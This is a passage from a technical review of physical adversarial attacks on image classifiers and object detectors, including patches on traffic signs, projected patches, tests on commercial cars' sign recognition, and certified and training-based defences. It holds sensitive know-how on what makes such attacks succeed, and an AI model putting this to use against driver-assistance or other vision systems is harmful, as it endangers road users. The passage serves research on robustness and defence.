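Yuan and Zhang also simulated patches on 28 road scenes from Waymo's driving data, where the patch was meant to keep the object detectors YOLOv8 and RT-DETR from detecting a traffic sign. Its effect weakened faster than on the everyday objects, and by different amounts depending on which way the camera moved. A car passes a roadside sign on one side only, so moving the camera one way makes the view of the sign more oblique, but moving it the other way doesn't.

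### Traffic signs in realistic light

AdvScene varied the camera's position but not the light. *REAP*, by Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, covers both, but tests detectors instead of classifiers. Its benchmark contains 14,651 traffic signs in real street photographs. For each sign, a program estimates the viewing angle and lighting, then draws the patch to match. An attack succeeds if the detector misses or misnames a sign that it had found without the patch. The attacker has white-box access and makes one patch for each class of sign.

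They compared this with a simpler kind of test, common in earlier work, where they put the patch on one clean, synthetic picture of each sign and pasted the sign onto random backgrounds. Each cell below gives the success rate in the simpler test, then in the realistic one.

| Patch size | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 inches | 73.1% / 39.2% | 88.6% / 38.9% | 56.9% / 28.0% |
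| 10 × 20 inches | 88.3% / 56.1% | 91.1% / 52.8% | 72.6% / 38.4% |
| Two of 10 × 20 inches | 99.6% / 82.0% | 100.0% / 86.1% | 96.4% / 83.5% |

The simple test always gave higher success rates than the realistic one, by as much as 50 percentage points for the smallest patch. Subtracting a fixed amount doesn't correct for this, because the signs that were easiest to attack in the simple test were often not the easiest in the realistic one. Hingun and colleagues therefore conclude that simple tests don't predict success. Two large patches still worked more than 80% of the time in the realistic test, but they cover so much of a sign that any driver would see them.

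Light explains much of the gap. The program adjusts every pixel value P of the patch by a simple rule,

P′ = αP + β

where α sets the contrast and β the brightness. It estimates both from the light and dark parts of the sign in the photograph. Suppose a sign stands in shade, with α = 0.35 and β = 0.10. Pure black in the patch becomes 0.10 and pure white becomes 0.45, so a pattern designed to use the full range from 0 to 1 has only about a third of its contrast left. When Hingun and colleagues left this adjustment out, the attack's success rate rose by 23 points on YOLOF and 14 on Faster R-CNN. Leaving out the correct perspective mattered less. Random colour changes during training, which might have prepared the patch for different light, didn't make it noticeably stronger.

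This ranking of light above geometry seems to contradict Yuan and Zhang only because the two studies cover different situations. Few street photographs show a sign from an extreme angle, since signs usually face the traffic. Yuan and Zhang photographed objects from all around and excluded changes in lighting. REAP is also a simulation. To check its drawing method, Hingun and colleagues photographed 44 pairs of signs with and without a real patch. The drawn pixels typically differed from the photographed ones by about 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is close but not exact.

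### What does the printer cost, and can a projector avoid it?

In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025) measured the loss from printing more directly, again on detectors. They made patches against YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN for five objects, including a cup, a bottle and a potted plant. The detectors' average confidence in the objects was 0.97 without a patch, 0.66 with a patch added digitally, and 0.90 with the same patches printed and stuck on. Printing and photographing the patches therefore removed about three quarters of their effect, even though the printer was an industrial model costing about $35,000 and the camera was only half a metre away.

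They blame colour errors and camera noise. They report that 99.34% of pixels differed between a digital patch and a photograph of the printed one, but this counts every difference, however slight. Two photographs of an unchanged scene, taken 30 seconds apart, differed in 78.26% of pixels. The largest single difference is slightly more informative. It averaged 221 out of 255 for the printed patches and 75 for the repeated photographs, though a slight misalignment at one sharp edge can produce a high value.

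Biton and colleagues overstate their case when they conclude that attackers have to make their patches in the physical world to be sure of success. They used the default settings of a software library, and patches designed for printing and strong variations might have lost less of their effect. One of their examples bears on Doan's idea that natural-looking patches survive printing well. When they used Hu and colleagues' BigGAN-based method against a cup, the digitally pasted patch lowered Faster R-CNN's confidence from 1.0 to 0.4, but the printed patch left it at 1.0.

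One alternative to printing a patch is to project it onto the object. The attacker photographs the result, uses the attack algorithm to update the patch, and projects the new version, repeating these steps until the detector's confidence is low enough. Because every photograph includes the real colours, lighting and camera noise, the updates account for them.

In the laboratory, this worked much better than printing. The table shows YOLOv3's confidence for four objects. Biton and colleagues used a camera with two lenses, and the last column shows the higher of the two lenses' confidence scores.

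| Object | Printed patch, one lens | Projected patch, one lens | Projected patch, higher of two lenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Car | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| Potted plant | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| Cup | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.53 |

In the last column, the detector's confidence in the car rose from 0.16 to 0.59 with the second lens, even though both lenses are on the same camera. A patch that adapts to one exact view may lose much of its effect a short distance to the side, as patches made without expectation over transformation do.

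The objects were also small and close to the camera. The car was a model 33 cm long, and no object was more than 1.5 metres away. In a separate set of 81 runs with this model car, the attack worked better at longer distances, with a median drop in confidence of 0.65% at half a metre and 76.53% at 1.5 metres. But beyond 1.5 metres the detector couldn't find the car even without a patch, so the attack worked best where the detector was already close to failing.

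A projector can add light to a surface but can't remove any, which limits it on dark objects. On white, light grey and yellow cups, the projected patch reduced Faster R-CNN's confidence to zero. On a blue cup, it reduced confidence by only 45%. Brighter projectors tended to do better. Changing the room light between 100 and 400 lux made no clear difference, but these are indoor levels. Biton and colleagues also demonstrated the method outdoors on a parked car and a stop sign. Unlike a sticker, a projected patch needs equipment that stays in place, with a clear line of sight, for as long as the attack lasts.

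### Tests on commercial cars

All these tests used models that researchers had chosen and could study. The sign-recognition system in a commercial car is closed, so the attacker has to rely on transfer or on trial and error. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered speed-limit signs, printed at full size, consistently fooled a commercial car's system in real driving. The paper describes this as the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system.

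Later results are much less favourable to the attacker. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested four car models from 2023 and 2024. One recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs, and one recognised both. Sign recognition systems generally use object detectors. Wang and colleagues rebuilt three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign, and generated each attack using two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. That gave 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign. They tested each combination in three drives at 5 miles per hour across the roof of a parking garage on sunny afternoons.

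The attack failed every time in 28 of the 30 combinations and succeeded every time in the other two. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between academic models. One of the three attacks had fooled an unnamed commercial car in its original paper but fooled none of these four.

Both successful attacks worked on the same car's stop-sign function. They had transferred to academic models less than half the time, and one of them less than a fifth of the time, so this car's function was an easier target than those models. The low average success rate therefore understates the risk to drivers who rely on this function.

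Three runs are too few to establish the success rate of any single combination, since an attack that works 30% of the time would still fail all three about a third of the time. But 84 failures in 84 runs make it very unlikely that most of these attacks had a moderate chance of working. The low speed probably helped the cars, because it gave the system several times as long as usual to spot the sign. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover the 50 metres to the sign at 5 miles per hour, and between 4 and 5 seconds at 25.

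Extra time helps a car that stores the signs it detects. Wang and colleagues showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still reacted as if the sign were there, because they had stored it with its position and cleared it only after passing.

With such a memory, an attacker who wants to hide a sign has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. An attacker who wants the car to see a sign that isn't there has to succeed only once. If there are n such moments and the attack works at each with probability p, independently of the others, the chances are

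hiding: pⁿ  appearing: 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.9 and n = 10, the hiding attack succeeds 35% of the time. With p = 0.5, it succeeds 0.1% of the time, while the appearing attack succeeds 99.9% of the time. Neighbouring video frames look alike, so real moments aren't independent and the true gap between the two attacks is smaller. When Wang and colleagues recalculated earlier results in a similar way, some hiding attacks with published success rates of roughly 50 to 90% dropped to 6.6% or less, even with white-box access.

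This is a good reason to distrust success rates averaged over frames, including Doan's 90% if the target system has a memory. It is a weaker explanation of the failures on the road, because the one car without this memory resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign function, and the only car that was fooled had the memory. Poor transfer from public detectors to the unknown ones inside the cars may be enough to explain most of the failures.

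Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. They added up the sales of five brands but tested cars from only four, including the fifth to keep the tested brands anonymous. They also assumed that every model of a brand behaves like the one they drove. The sunlight in these tests, at 25,000 to 30,000 lux, was at least 60 times as bright as the strongest light in Biton's study of room light, so a projected pattern would probably be hard to see on a real road by day.

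### What would a whole generated image need?

A patch covers only part of a scene, so an attacker can print it and place it in real surroundings. A fully generated image includes its own background, lighting and viewpoint. The attacker can get such an image to a classifier in three ways, which differ greatly in difficulty.

Most generated attacks assume that the attacker submits the image file directly, for example by uploading it to a website. This is the easiest route because it needs no printer or camera. The website may still shrink or compress the image, which can be enough to undo an attack like Latent-HSJA, whose images end right on the border between two labels.

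Printing the image as a poster brings back every problem on the list, along with the poster's edges and whatever stands around it. Posters can work in principle. Brown and colleagues mention earlier experiments by Kurakin and colleagues, whose printed adversarial pictures still fooled classifiers under different lighting and orientations, and by Evtimov and colleagues, who printed a large poster that looked like a stop sign. Those attacks started from an existing picture or sign. For a generated picture, the attacker would have to search for a code z that works on average after random distortions t:

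max over z of E_t [ log f(y_target | t(g(z, y_source))) ]

Song's loss has no such average, so there is little reason to expect its pictures to work in front of a camera. In their table of earlier attacks, Casper and colleagues list Song's method as having no physical-world demonstration. They list PhysGAN, a 2020 method by Kong and colleagues for autonomous driving, as having one. In their own printed test, Casper and colleagues used only patches.

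An attacker could use a poster to make a car detect a road sign that isn't there, which is called an appearing attack. If the car remembers signs, the attacker has to fool it only once.

The hardest route is to manufacture the object in the picture, as Song's counterfeit stop sign would require. A flat sign is fairly simple to make, and solid objects can be made too. Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle that a network classified as a rifle from many angles, but they altered the surface of a known shape rather than using a generator to design a new object.

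A manufacturer can't tell from a picture of a counterfeit sign which part of the picture fools the classifier. It could be the font, a shadow across the sign or the trees behind it, and the factory can reproduce only the sign. To make sure the sign itself fools the classifier, the attacker would have to keep its design fixed while varying the background, light and angle during the search. Universal patches are made in almost the same way. The result would be a patch as large as the sign, with a generator to keep it looking like a stop sign.

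## Do defences built against small noise stop these attacks, and what does?

Researchers designed adversarial training and most certified defences for an attacker who adds small noise to a real picture. Adversarial training looks for the model parameters θ that minimise

E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

PGD approximates the inner maximum by finding noise δ that raises the loss L on each training picture x. Training then adjusts θ to lower L on the noisy pictures, which all lie within ε of a real one. A noise certificate covers the same region around a given picture.

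Patches and generated images generally lie outside this region, so neither the training nor the proof covers them. The model may still resist them if it has learned something that also helps against other attacks, but only testing can show whether it does.

### Does resistance to noise carry over?

Training against small noise seems to help classifiers a little. Patches generated by Luo and colleagues fooled a MobileNetV2 with this training 11 percentage points less often than an ordinary one.

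The most detailed comparison is on object detectors. In *PBCAT* (2025), Li, Zhu and colleagues tested three person detectors against a patch (AdvPatch) and two patterns that cover a person's clothing (AdvTexture and AdvCaT). The table gives average precision, a detection score with a maximum of 100%. The last column shows the paper's own method, which trains detectors on patches and small noise together.

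| Detector | Attack | Ordinary training | Small-noise training | PBCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | AdvPatch | 37.3% | 56.1% | 77.6% |
| Faster R-CNN | AdvTexture | 0.2% | 30.5% | 60.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | AdvCaT | 0.3% | 39.6% | 56.4% |
| FCOS | AdvPatch | 53.9% | 29.9% | 58.0% |
| FCOS | AdvTexture | 0.0% | 30.1% | 55.1% |
| FCOS | AdvCaT | 0.1% | 17.7% | 26.0% |
| DN-DETR | AdvPatch | 2.4% | 23.5% | 56.3% |
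| DN-DETR | AdvTexture | 0.3% | 0.0% | 16.8% |
| DN-DETR | AdvCaT | 2.8% | 0.1% | 56.8% |

Training against small noise can help against these attacks, but not reliably. It raised the score in six of the table's nine rows, sometimes by a lot, but it made FCOS much easier to fool with a patch and didn't help DN-DETR against clothing. Results also depend on the training method. Against AdvTexture, Faster R-CNN scored 30.5% with the method in the table but only 1.4% with another noise-training method, MTD.

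Training on patches alone carried over even less. Faster R-CNN trained this way scored 1.6% against AdvTexture, 0.8% against AdvCaT and 35.4% against AdvPatch, and the AdvPatch score was no better than with ordinary training. When Li and colleagues combined the training patches with small noise over the whole picture, the scores rose to 24.9%, 19.5% and 72.8%.

Poursaeed and colleagues tested generated images on an ImageNet classifier certified by randomized smoothing. This method, from Cohen and colleagues, adds random noise to many copies of a picture and returns the classifier's most common answer. It provably guarantees that changes within a certain L2 distance won't alter that answer. The classifier's accuracy was 63.1% on clean pictures, 37.8% on pictures with altered noise variables and 21.7% on pictures with altered style variables. Poursaeed and colleagues describe this as breaking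 the defence. The proof still holds because it covers only changes within the L2 limit, and the same is true of the certified digit classifiers that Song and colleagues fooled.

### Why can a limit on area be certified?

A colour patch of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values that the attacker can choose freely, so nobody can test every combination. A defence can instead cover the patch, which removes its effect on the answer whatever its pattern. The defender doesn't know where the patch is, but a picture of 224 by 224 pixels has only 193 × 193 = 37,249 possible positions for it, and a few large masks are enough to ensure that at least one covers the patch wherever it is.

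In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2026) calculate how many masks are needed to hide a patch wherever it is in the picture. A mask of width M completely hides a patch of width p only if the patch's centre is at least p/2 from each edge of the mask, so the centre must fall within a strip of width M − p. A picture of width L therefore needs L/(M − p) masks per side, rounded up. For a picture 224 pixels wide, with 88-pixel masks and the 32-pixel patch, that is 224/56 = 4 per side, or 16 masks in all.

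PatchCleanser, a 2022 defence by Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, applies such a set of masks in two rounds. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, describe essentially this rule:

1. Classify the picture as it is. Then classify one copy per mask, with the area under the mask blanked out.
2. If every masked copy gets the same answer as the unmasked picture, return that answer.
3. Otherwise, take each copy whose answer differs, and add each mask in turn as a second mask. If a copy keeps its answer under every second mask, return that answer.
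4. If no copy passes this test, return the answer for the unmasked picture.

### An example with three masks

Suppose three masks, A, B and C, are enough to cover every possible patch position. A picture shows a banana and a patch that mask B hides completely. The classifier labels the unmasked picture "toaster".

| First mask | Answer | With A added | With B added | With C added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
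| A | teapot | teapot | banana | teapot |
| B | banana | banana | banana | banana |
| C | toaster | not needed | not needed | not needed |

Copy C gives the same answer as the unmasked picture, so only copies A and B, which differ from it, go to the second round. Copy A's answer changes from "teapot" when mask B hides the patch, so it fails. Copy B's answer stays "banana" throughout, so the defence returns "banana". The first round alone would have left the defence with three different answers and no way to choose between them.

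To issue a certificate, the defender takes a clean picture and classifies it under every pair of masks, including each mask on its own. If the answer is right every time, no single patch of the stated size can change the defence's answer. The proof is short:

- The copy whose mask hides the patch is identical to the same masked copy of the clean picture. It therefore gets the right answer and keeps it under every second mask.
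- A copy with a wrong answer loses that answer when the second mask hides the patch, so it never passes.
- If the unmasked picture gets a wrong answer, the copy that hides the patch differs from it, goes to the second round and passes. If the unmasked picture gets the right answer, any copy that goes to the second round is wrong and fails, so the defence returns the right answer.

This condition is strict because two masks of 88 by 88 pixels can hide nearly a third of the picture, and the classifier has to recognise the object wherever the masks are. Researchers make this easier by training the classifier on pictures with random squares missing.

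### Limiting what each part of the network can see

An older approach changes the network itself. In the toy network from earlier, a banana filled 20 of the 49 cells with 3 units each, and a patch on 4 cells could change the answer to "toaster" because a cell's score had no upper limit. If the defender limits every score to between 0 and 3, a patched cell can lower the "banana" total by at most 3 and raise the "toaster" total by at most 3, so 4 cells can change the difference by at most 24. The banana leads by 60, so its answer is certified. An object that fills only 4 cells can't be certified, because it leads by only 12.

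This calculation works only if the patch affects just a few cells. In a 224-pixel picture each cell is 32 pixels wide, so a 32-pixel patch can touch at most two cells in each direction, or 4 in total. But in an ordinary deep network the score at one position can depend on most of the picture, so one patch could change all 49 scores. The defender therefore uses a network with a small receptive field, which is the part of the picture that can affect a given score.

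Clipped BagNet, from 2020, limits the scores in this way. PatchGuard, from 2021, combines a small receptive field with masking. The drawback is that many objects are hard to recognise from small pieces. For example, a square of brown fur could belong to a dog or a bear. These defences also need a particular kind of network, whereas PatchCleanser can use any classifier.

### How many pictures can these defences certify?

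Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures for which the defence gives the right answer and proves that no patch of the stated size can change it. It is a lower limit on accuracy under any such attack, including future ones. The table shows results on ImageNet for patches of about 32 by 32 pixels, or 2% of the picture. The first four rows come from Lyu and colleagues and the last two from Zhou and colleagues.

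| Defence | Accuracy on clean pictures | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (vision transformer) | 84.8% | none |
| PatchGuard (better of two versions) | 54.6% | 26.0% |
| PatchCleanser | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| CertMask | 84.5% | 75.5% |
| PatchCURE (a faster successor to PatchCleanser) | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| MRCert | 81.3% | 39.5% |

PatchCleanser more than doubled PatchGuard's certified accuracy and lost hardly any ordinary accuracy. Certified accuracy also depends on patch size and on how hard the classification task is. On ImageNet, PatchCleanser's certified accuracy fell from 66.4% with patches covering 1% of the picture to 59.0% with patches covering 3%. On ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, it was 96.4% with patches covering 2%.

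CertMask appears to do much better still, and it uses only one round of masking. Its computation grows in proportion to the number of masks n, whereas PatchCleanser's can grow with n². CertMask's masks overlap so that at least k of them hide any patch. If the classifier gives every masked copy the same label, the defence returns that label. If the labels differ and one class appears exactly k times, it returns that class, and otherwise it returns the most common one.

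Lyu and colleagues prove that the masks cover every patch position, but this doesn't prove that the voting rule works. For example, with 12 masks and k = 2, a clean picture might be classified as "banana" under every mask. After an attacker adds a patch, the two masked copies that hide it still get "banana", but nine of the others could get "toaster" and one "banana". No class then appears exactly twice, so the defence returns the most common answer, "toaster". Unless the certification procedure checks something more than the paper describes, the 75.5% is not a guaranteed accuracy.

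Lyu and colleagues report a certified accuracy of about 66.8% for patches 130 pixels wide, which cover a third of the picture. This is hard to reconcile with their results for different mask sizes. Masks must be wider than 130 pixels to hide such a patch, but they report only 62% for 120-pixel masks and find that larger masks lower certified accuracy.

It is also uncertain whether CertMask needs less computation than PatchCleanser. In the 2% test, CertMask used masks of 48 pixels with k = 6, which takes 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks by the paper's formula. The 16 larger masks in the earlier example give only 136 combinations of one or two, and PatchCleanser doesn't need all of these for most clean pictures, because it stops after the first round if all the copies agree. Computation proportional to n is no advantage if n has to be much larger, and Lyu and colleagues report no running times.

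### Certifying a picture that may already have a patch

PatchCleanser's certificate requires a clean picture, but a system in use may receive one that already has a patch. If the patch has fooled the classifier, the masked copy that hides the patch gets a different answer from the unmasked picture, so a check that every masked copy agrees with the unmasked picture always fails. PatchCleanser may still return the right answer, but the user gets no proof that it is right.

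MRCert provides such a proof for some pictures by testing combinations of up to four masks. Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 random ImageNet pictures with patches of 16 by 16 pixels, about 0.5% of the area. Among the pictures where the patch fooled the unprotected classifier, MRCert gave the right answer with a certificate for 35.1%, while PatchCURE did so for none. With 32-pixel patches, MRCert's rate was 24.8%.

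The extra tests lower certified accuracy on clean pictures from PatchCURE's 63.5% to 57.8% with 16-pixel patches, and by 14 percentage points with 32-pixel patches. MRCert took 34 hours on one graphics card to certify ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures, or about 2.4 seconds per picture. Zhou and colleagues report 38 to 40 hours for PatchCleanser. Both are fast enough to check uploaded photographs one at a time, but far too slow for video.

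### One patch, of a known size

All these certificates assume that the defender knows the maximum patch size in advance. Zhou and colleagues' main proofs also assume a single square patch. The extended version of Lyu's paper, *CertMask* (2025), allows any shape that fits inside the stated rectangle, and several patches if they are close enough together for one mask to hide them all. Two thin crossing strips that reach towards the corners cover little of the picture, but only a mask over nearly the whole picture would hide them.

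Two separate patches are much harder to certify against than one. For two patches, PatchCleanser's approach needs combinations of up to four masks, and 16 masks give 2,516 such combinations. Zhou and colleagues report that neither PatchCURE nor VOT-CrossCert, a different type of defence, could certify any picture against two patches of 48 by 48 pixels.

Many of the attacks in earlier sections also use patches larger than the certificates cover. Brown's patches needed about 10% of the picture to work reliably, and Doan's flowers covered 10 to 20%. Certificates for 1 to 3% don't cover either attack, although they do cover Karmon's 2% patches. Even a small printed sticker can exceed the limit if the camera is close enough. In the earlier camera example, a 10 cm sticker spans 39 pixels from half a metre away, so a 32-pixel certificate would apply only at distances of about 60 cm or more.

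### Training on patches

Adversarial training can include patches as well as noise. Casper and colleagues tried this with attacks made by BigGAN. For each of five pairs of similar classes, such as lion and tiger, they made sets of 1,024 pictures. Half the pictures in each set carried an attack, so the network couldn't use the presence of a patch as a clue to the class. After training, accuracy at telling the two classes apart rose by an average of 60 percentage points for patches and 42 points across all three kinds of attack they tried.

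This is a large improvement, but on an easy version of the problem, because the network chose between only two classes and had trained on the same kind of attack. A real attacker would make new patches against the retrained network, but Casper and colleagues don't report trying this.

PBCAT applies patch training to detectors, where a picture may contain many objects. To prepare a training picture, it does the following:

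1. Choose a random square inside an object's bounding box.
2. Divide the square into 64 smaller ones and compute the gradient of the detector's loss in each.
3. Keep the half with the largest gradients, where changes affect the detector most.
4. Change pixel values there by up to 64/255, and add noise of up to 4/255 over the whole picture.

Choosing the squares by gradient improves the defence. When Li and colleagues chose half of them at random, the score against AdvPatch fell from 77.6% to 59.0%. In a version with 16 smaller squares, doubling the width of the training patch lowered the score from 78.3% to 63.4%, perhaps because the patch hid too much of the object. Reusing gradients between steps keeps the amount of computation in training close to normal.

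PBCAT had the highest score in every row of the earlier table, and Faster R-CNN lost less than one percentage point on unattacked pictures from the same person dataset. But these scores come from particular attacks and don't guarantee protection, and AdvTexture still reduced DN-DETR to 16.8%. Li and colleagues also tested PBCAT on four videos of people wearing adversarial clothing and report that it detected the wearers in most frames. Attacks are often weaker after printing, and Li and colleagues argue that this usual weakening makes digital tests enough. However, Yuan and Zhang's printed patches worked better than digitally pasted ones from most camera positions.

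### Detecting and removing patches

Other defences try to find the patch. *SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) relies on the fact that a universal patch works on almost any picture. It uses Grad-CAM to find the region of a suspect picture most responsible for the classifier's answer, then pastes that region onto a set of clean pictures. If the classifier now gives most of them the same answer as the suspect picture, the region is probably an attack.

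A large harmless region can also cause errors just by covering things up. SentiNet therefore repeats the test with the region's content replaced by random noise. A region is suspicious if it changes many answers with its own content but few with noise.

SentiNet detected 96.22% of attacks on average and correctly passed 95.36% of clean pictures. These averages also cover attacks on networks that someone had tampered with beforehand. The false-alarm rate of 4.64% would be a problem where attacks are rare. If one picture in 1,000 had a patch, SentiNet would raise about 48 false alarms for every patch it detected.

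The method also depends on the patch being universal and the main cause of the classifier's answer. A patch made for a single image may be neither. For example, Grad-CAM's hottest point usually lay outside Dutta and Zhang's patches.

Methods that remove patches usually black out or smooth suspicious areas before the detector processes the picture. Li and colleagues tested ten defences that don't use adversarial training, most of which detect, remove or filter out patches, against attackers who knew how the defences worked. On Faster R-CNN, the best defence, Jedi, raised the score against AdvPatch from 37.3% to 64.4%, and SAC raised it to 57.1%, both slightly better than small-noise training. But LGS lowered the score to 24.1%, and none of the ten exceeded 6% against either clothing attack.

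### Why must the attacker know about the defence?

Testing a defence on existing patches shows only that it stops patches made without it in mind. An attacker who knows about the defence can include it in the search for a new patch. If it removes areas with busy texture, the attacker can add a penalty for busy texture to the loss and look for a smooth patch that still fools the classifier. If it blocks the gradient, for example by rounding pixel values, the attacker can estimate the gradient another way. Poursaeed and colleagues cite work by Athalye and colleagues showing that many defences against small noise had seemed strong only because they hid the gradient.

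Chou and colleagues did test SentiNet this way, with seven attacks on its components. They report that a patch could avoid detection only by becoming so weak that it no longer worked on most pictures. This is plausible for universal patches, because SentiNet tests for the property that makes them useful to an attacker, which is that they work on many pictures. A defence with a valid certificate doesn't need such tests, because the proof covers every attack within the stated limit.

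### Why do generated images have no such certificate?

A certificate needs an exact description of the pictures it covers. For noise, this is every picture within ε of x, and for patches, it is every picture that differs from x only inside some small square. For generated images, it would be every picture in which people see, say, a 3. No one has a formula for that set, and such a formula would be a perfect classifier of 3s. Poursaeed and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how even to define a provable defence against such images.

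Certifying a classifier on every image a particular generator can produce wouldn't cover images from other generators. The proof would also rely on the generator always producing the requested class, and real generators sometimes produce the wrong one.

Researchers have instead tried training on generated examples. Poursaeed and colleagues trained on their own StyleGAN pictures and, for comparison, on pictures made by Song's method. The table shows accuracy before and after the extra training.

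| Pictures used in training | Task | Clean pictures | Adversarial pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poursaeed's | Scenes (LSUN) | 88.9% → 89.5% | 0.0% → 78.4% |
| Poursaeed's | Faces (CelebA-HQ) | 95.7% → 96.2% | 0.0% → 83.6% |
| Song's | Digits (MNIST) | 99.5% → 98.2% | 12.8% → 84.5% |
| Song's | House numbers (SVHN) | 97.8% → 96.4% | 14.9% → 86.4% |
| Song's | Faces (CelebA) | 98.0% → 96.9% | 16.2% → 85.9% |

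Training on either set of pictures made the classifiers much more resistant. Poursaeed's pictures also slightly improved accuracy on clean pictures, while Song's lowered it by 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points. Poursaeed and colleagues attribute the difference to their pictures staying closer to real ones, partly because they left out any that took more than 10 steps to fool the classifier. Wrong labels may also contribute, since raters saw a different digit or none in more than a tenth of the pictures Song made against certified defences.

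The gains on adversarial pictures probably overstate how much retraining protects the classifiers. The original classifiers scored 0% on Poursaeed's pictures, which suggests that the attack had targeted them. The retrained classifiers may do worse if an attacker searches for new pictures that fool them.

Another defence, diffusion purification, adds random noise to an incoming picture and uses a diffusion model to remove it before classification. This can remove faint adversarial noise too, because the diffusion model redraws the picture as something more typical. Generated attacks are harder to stop because the image may already be typical of what the diffusion model produces, in which case the model is likely to change it little. The patch attack by Lin and colleagues also casts doubt on purification, because it adds noise to the patch and removes it at every update, much as a purifier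 would, and still finds patches that fool a detector.
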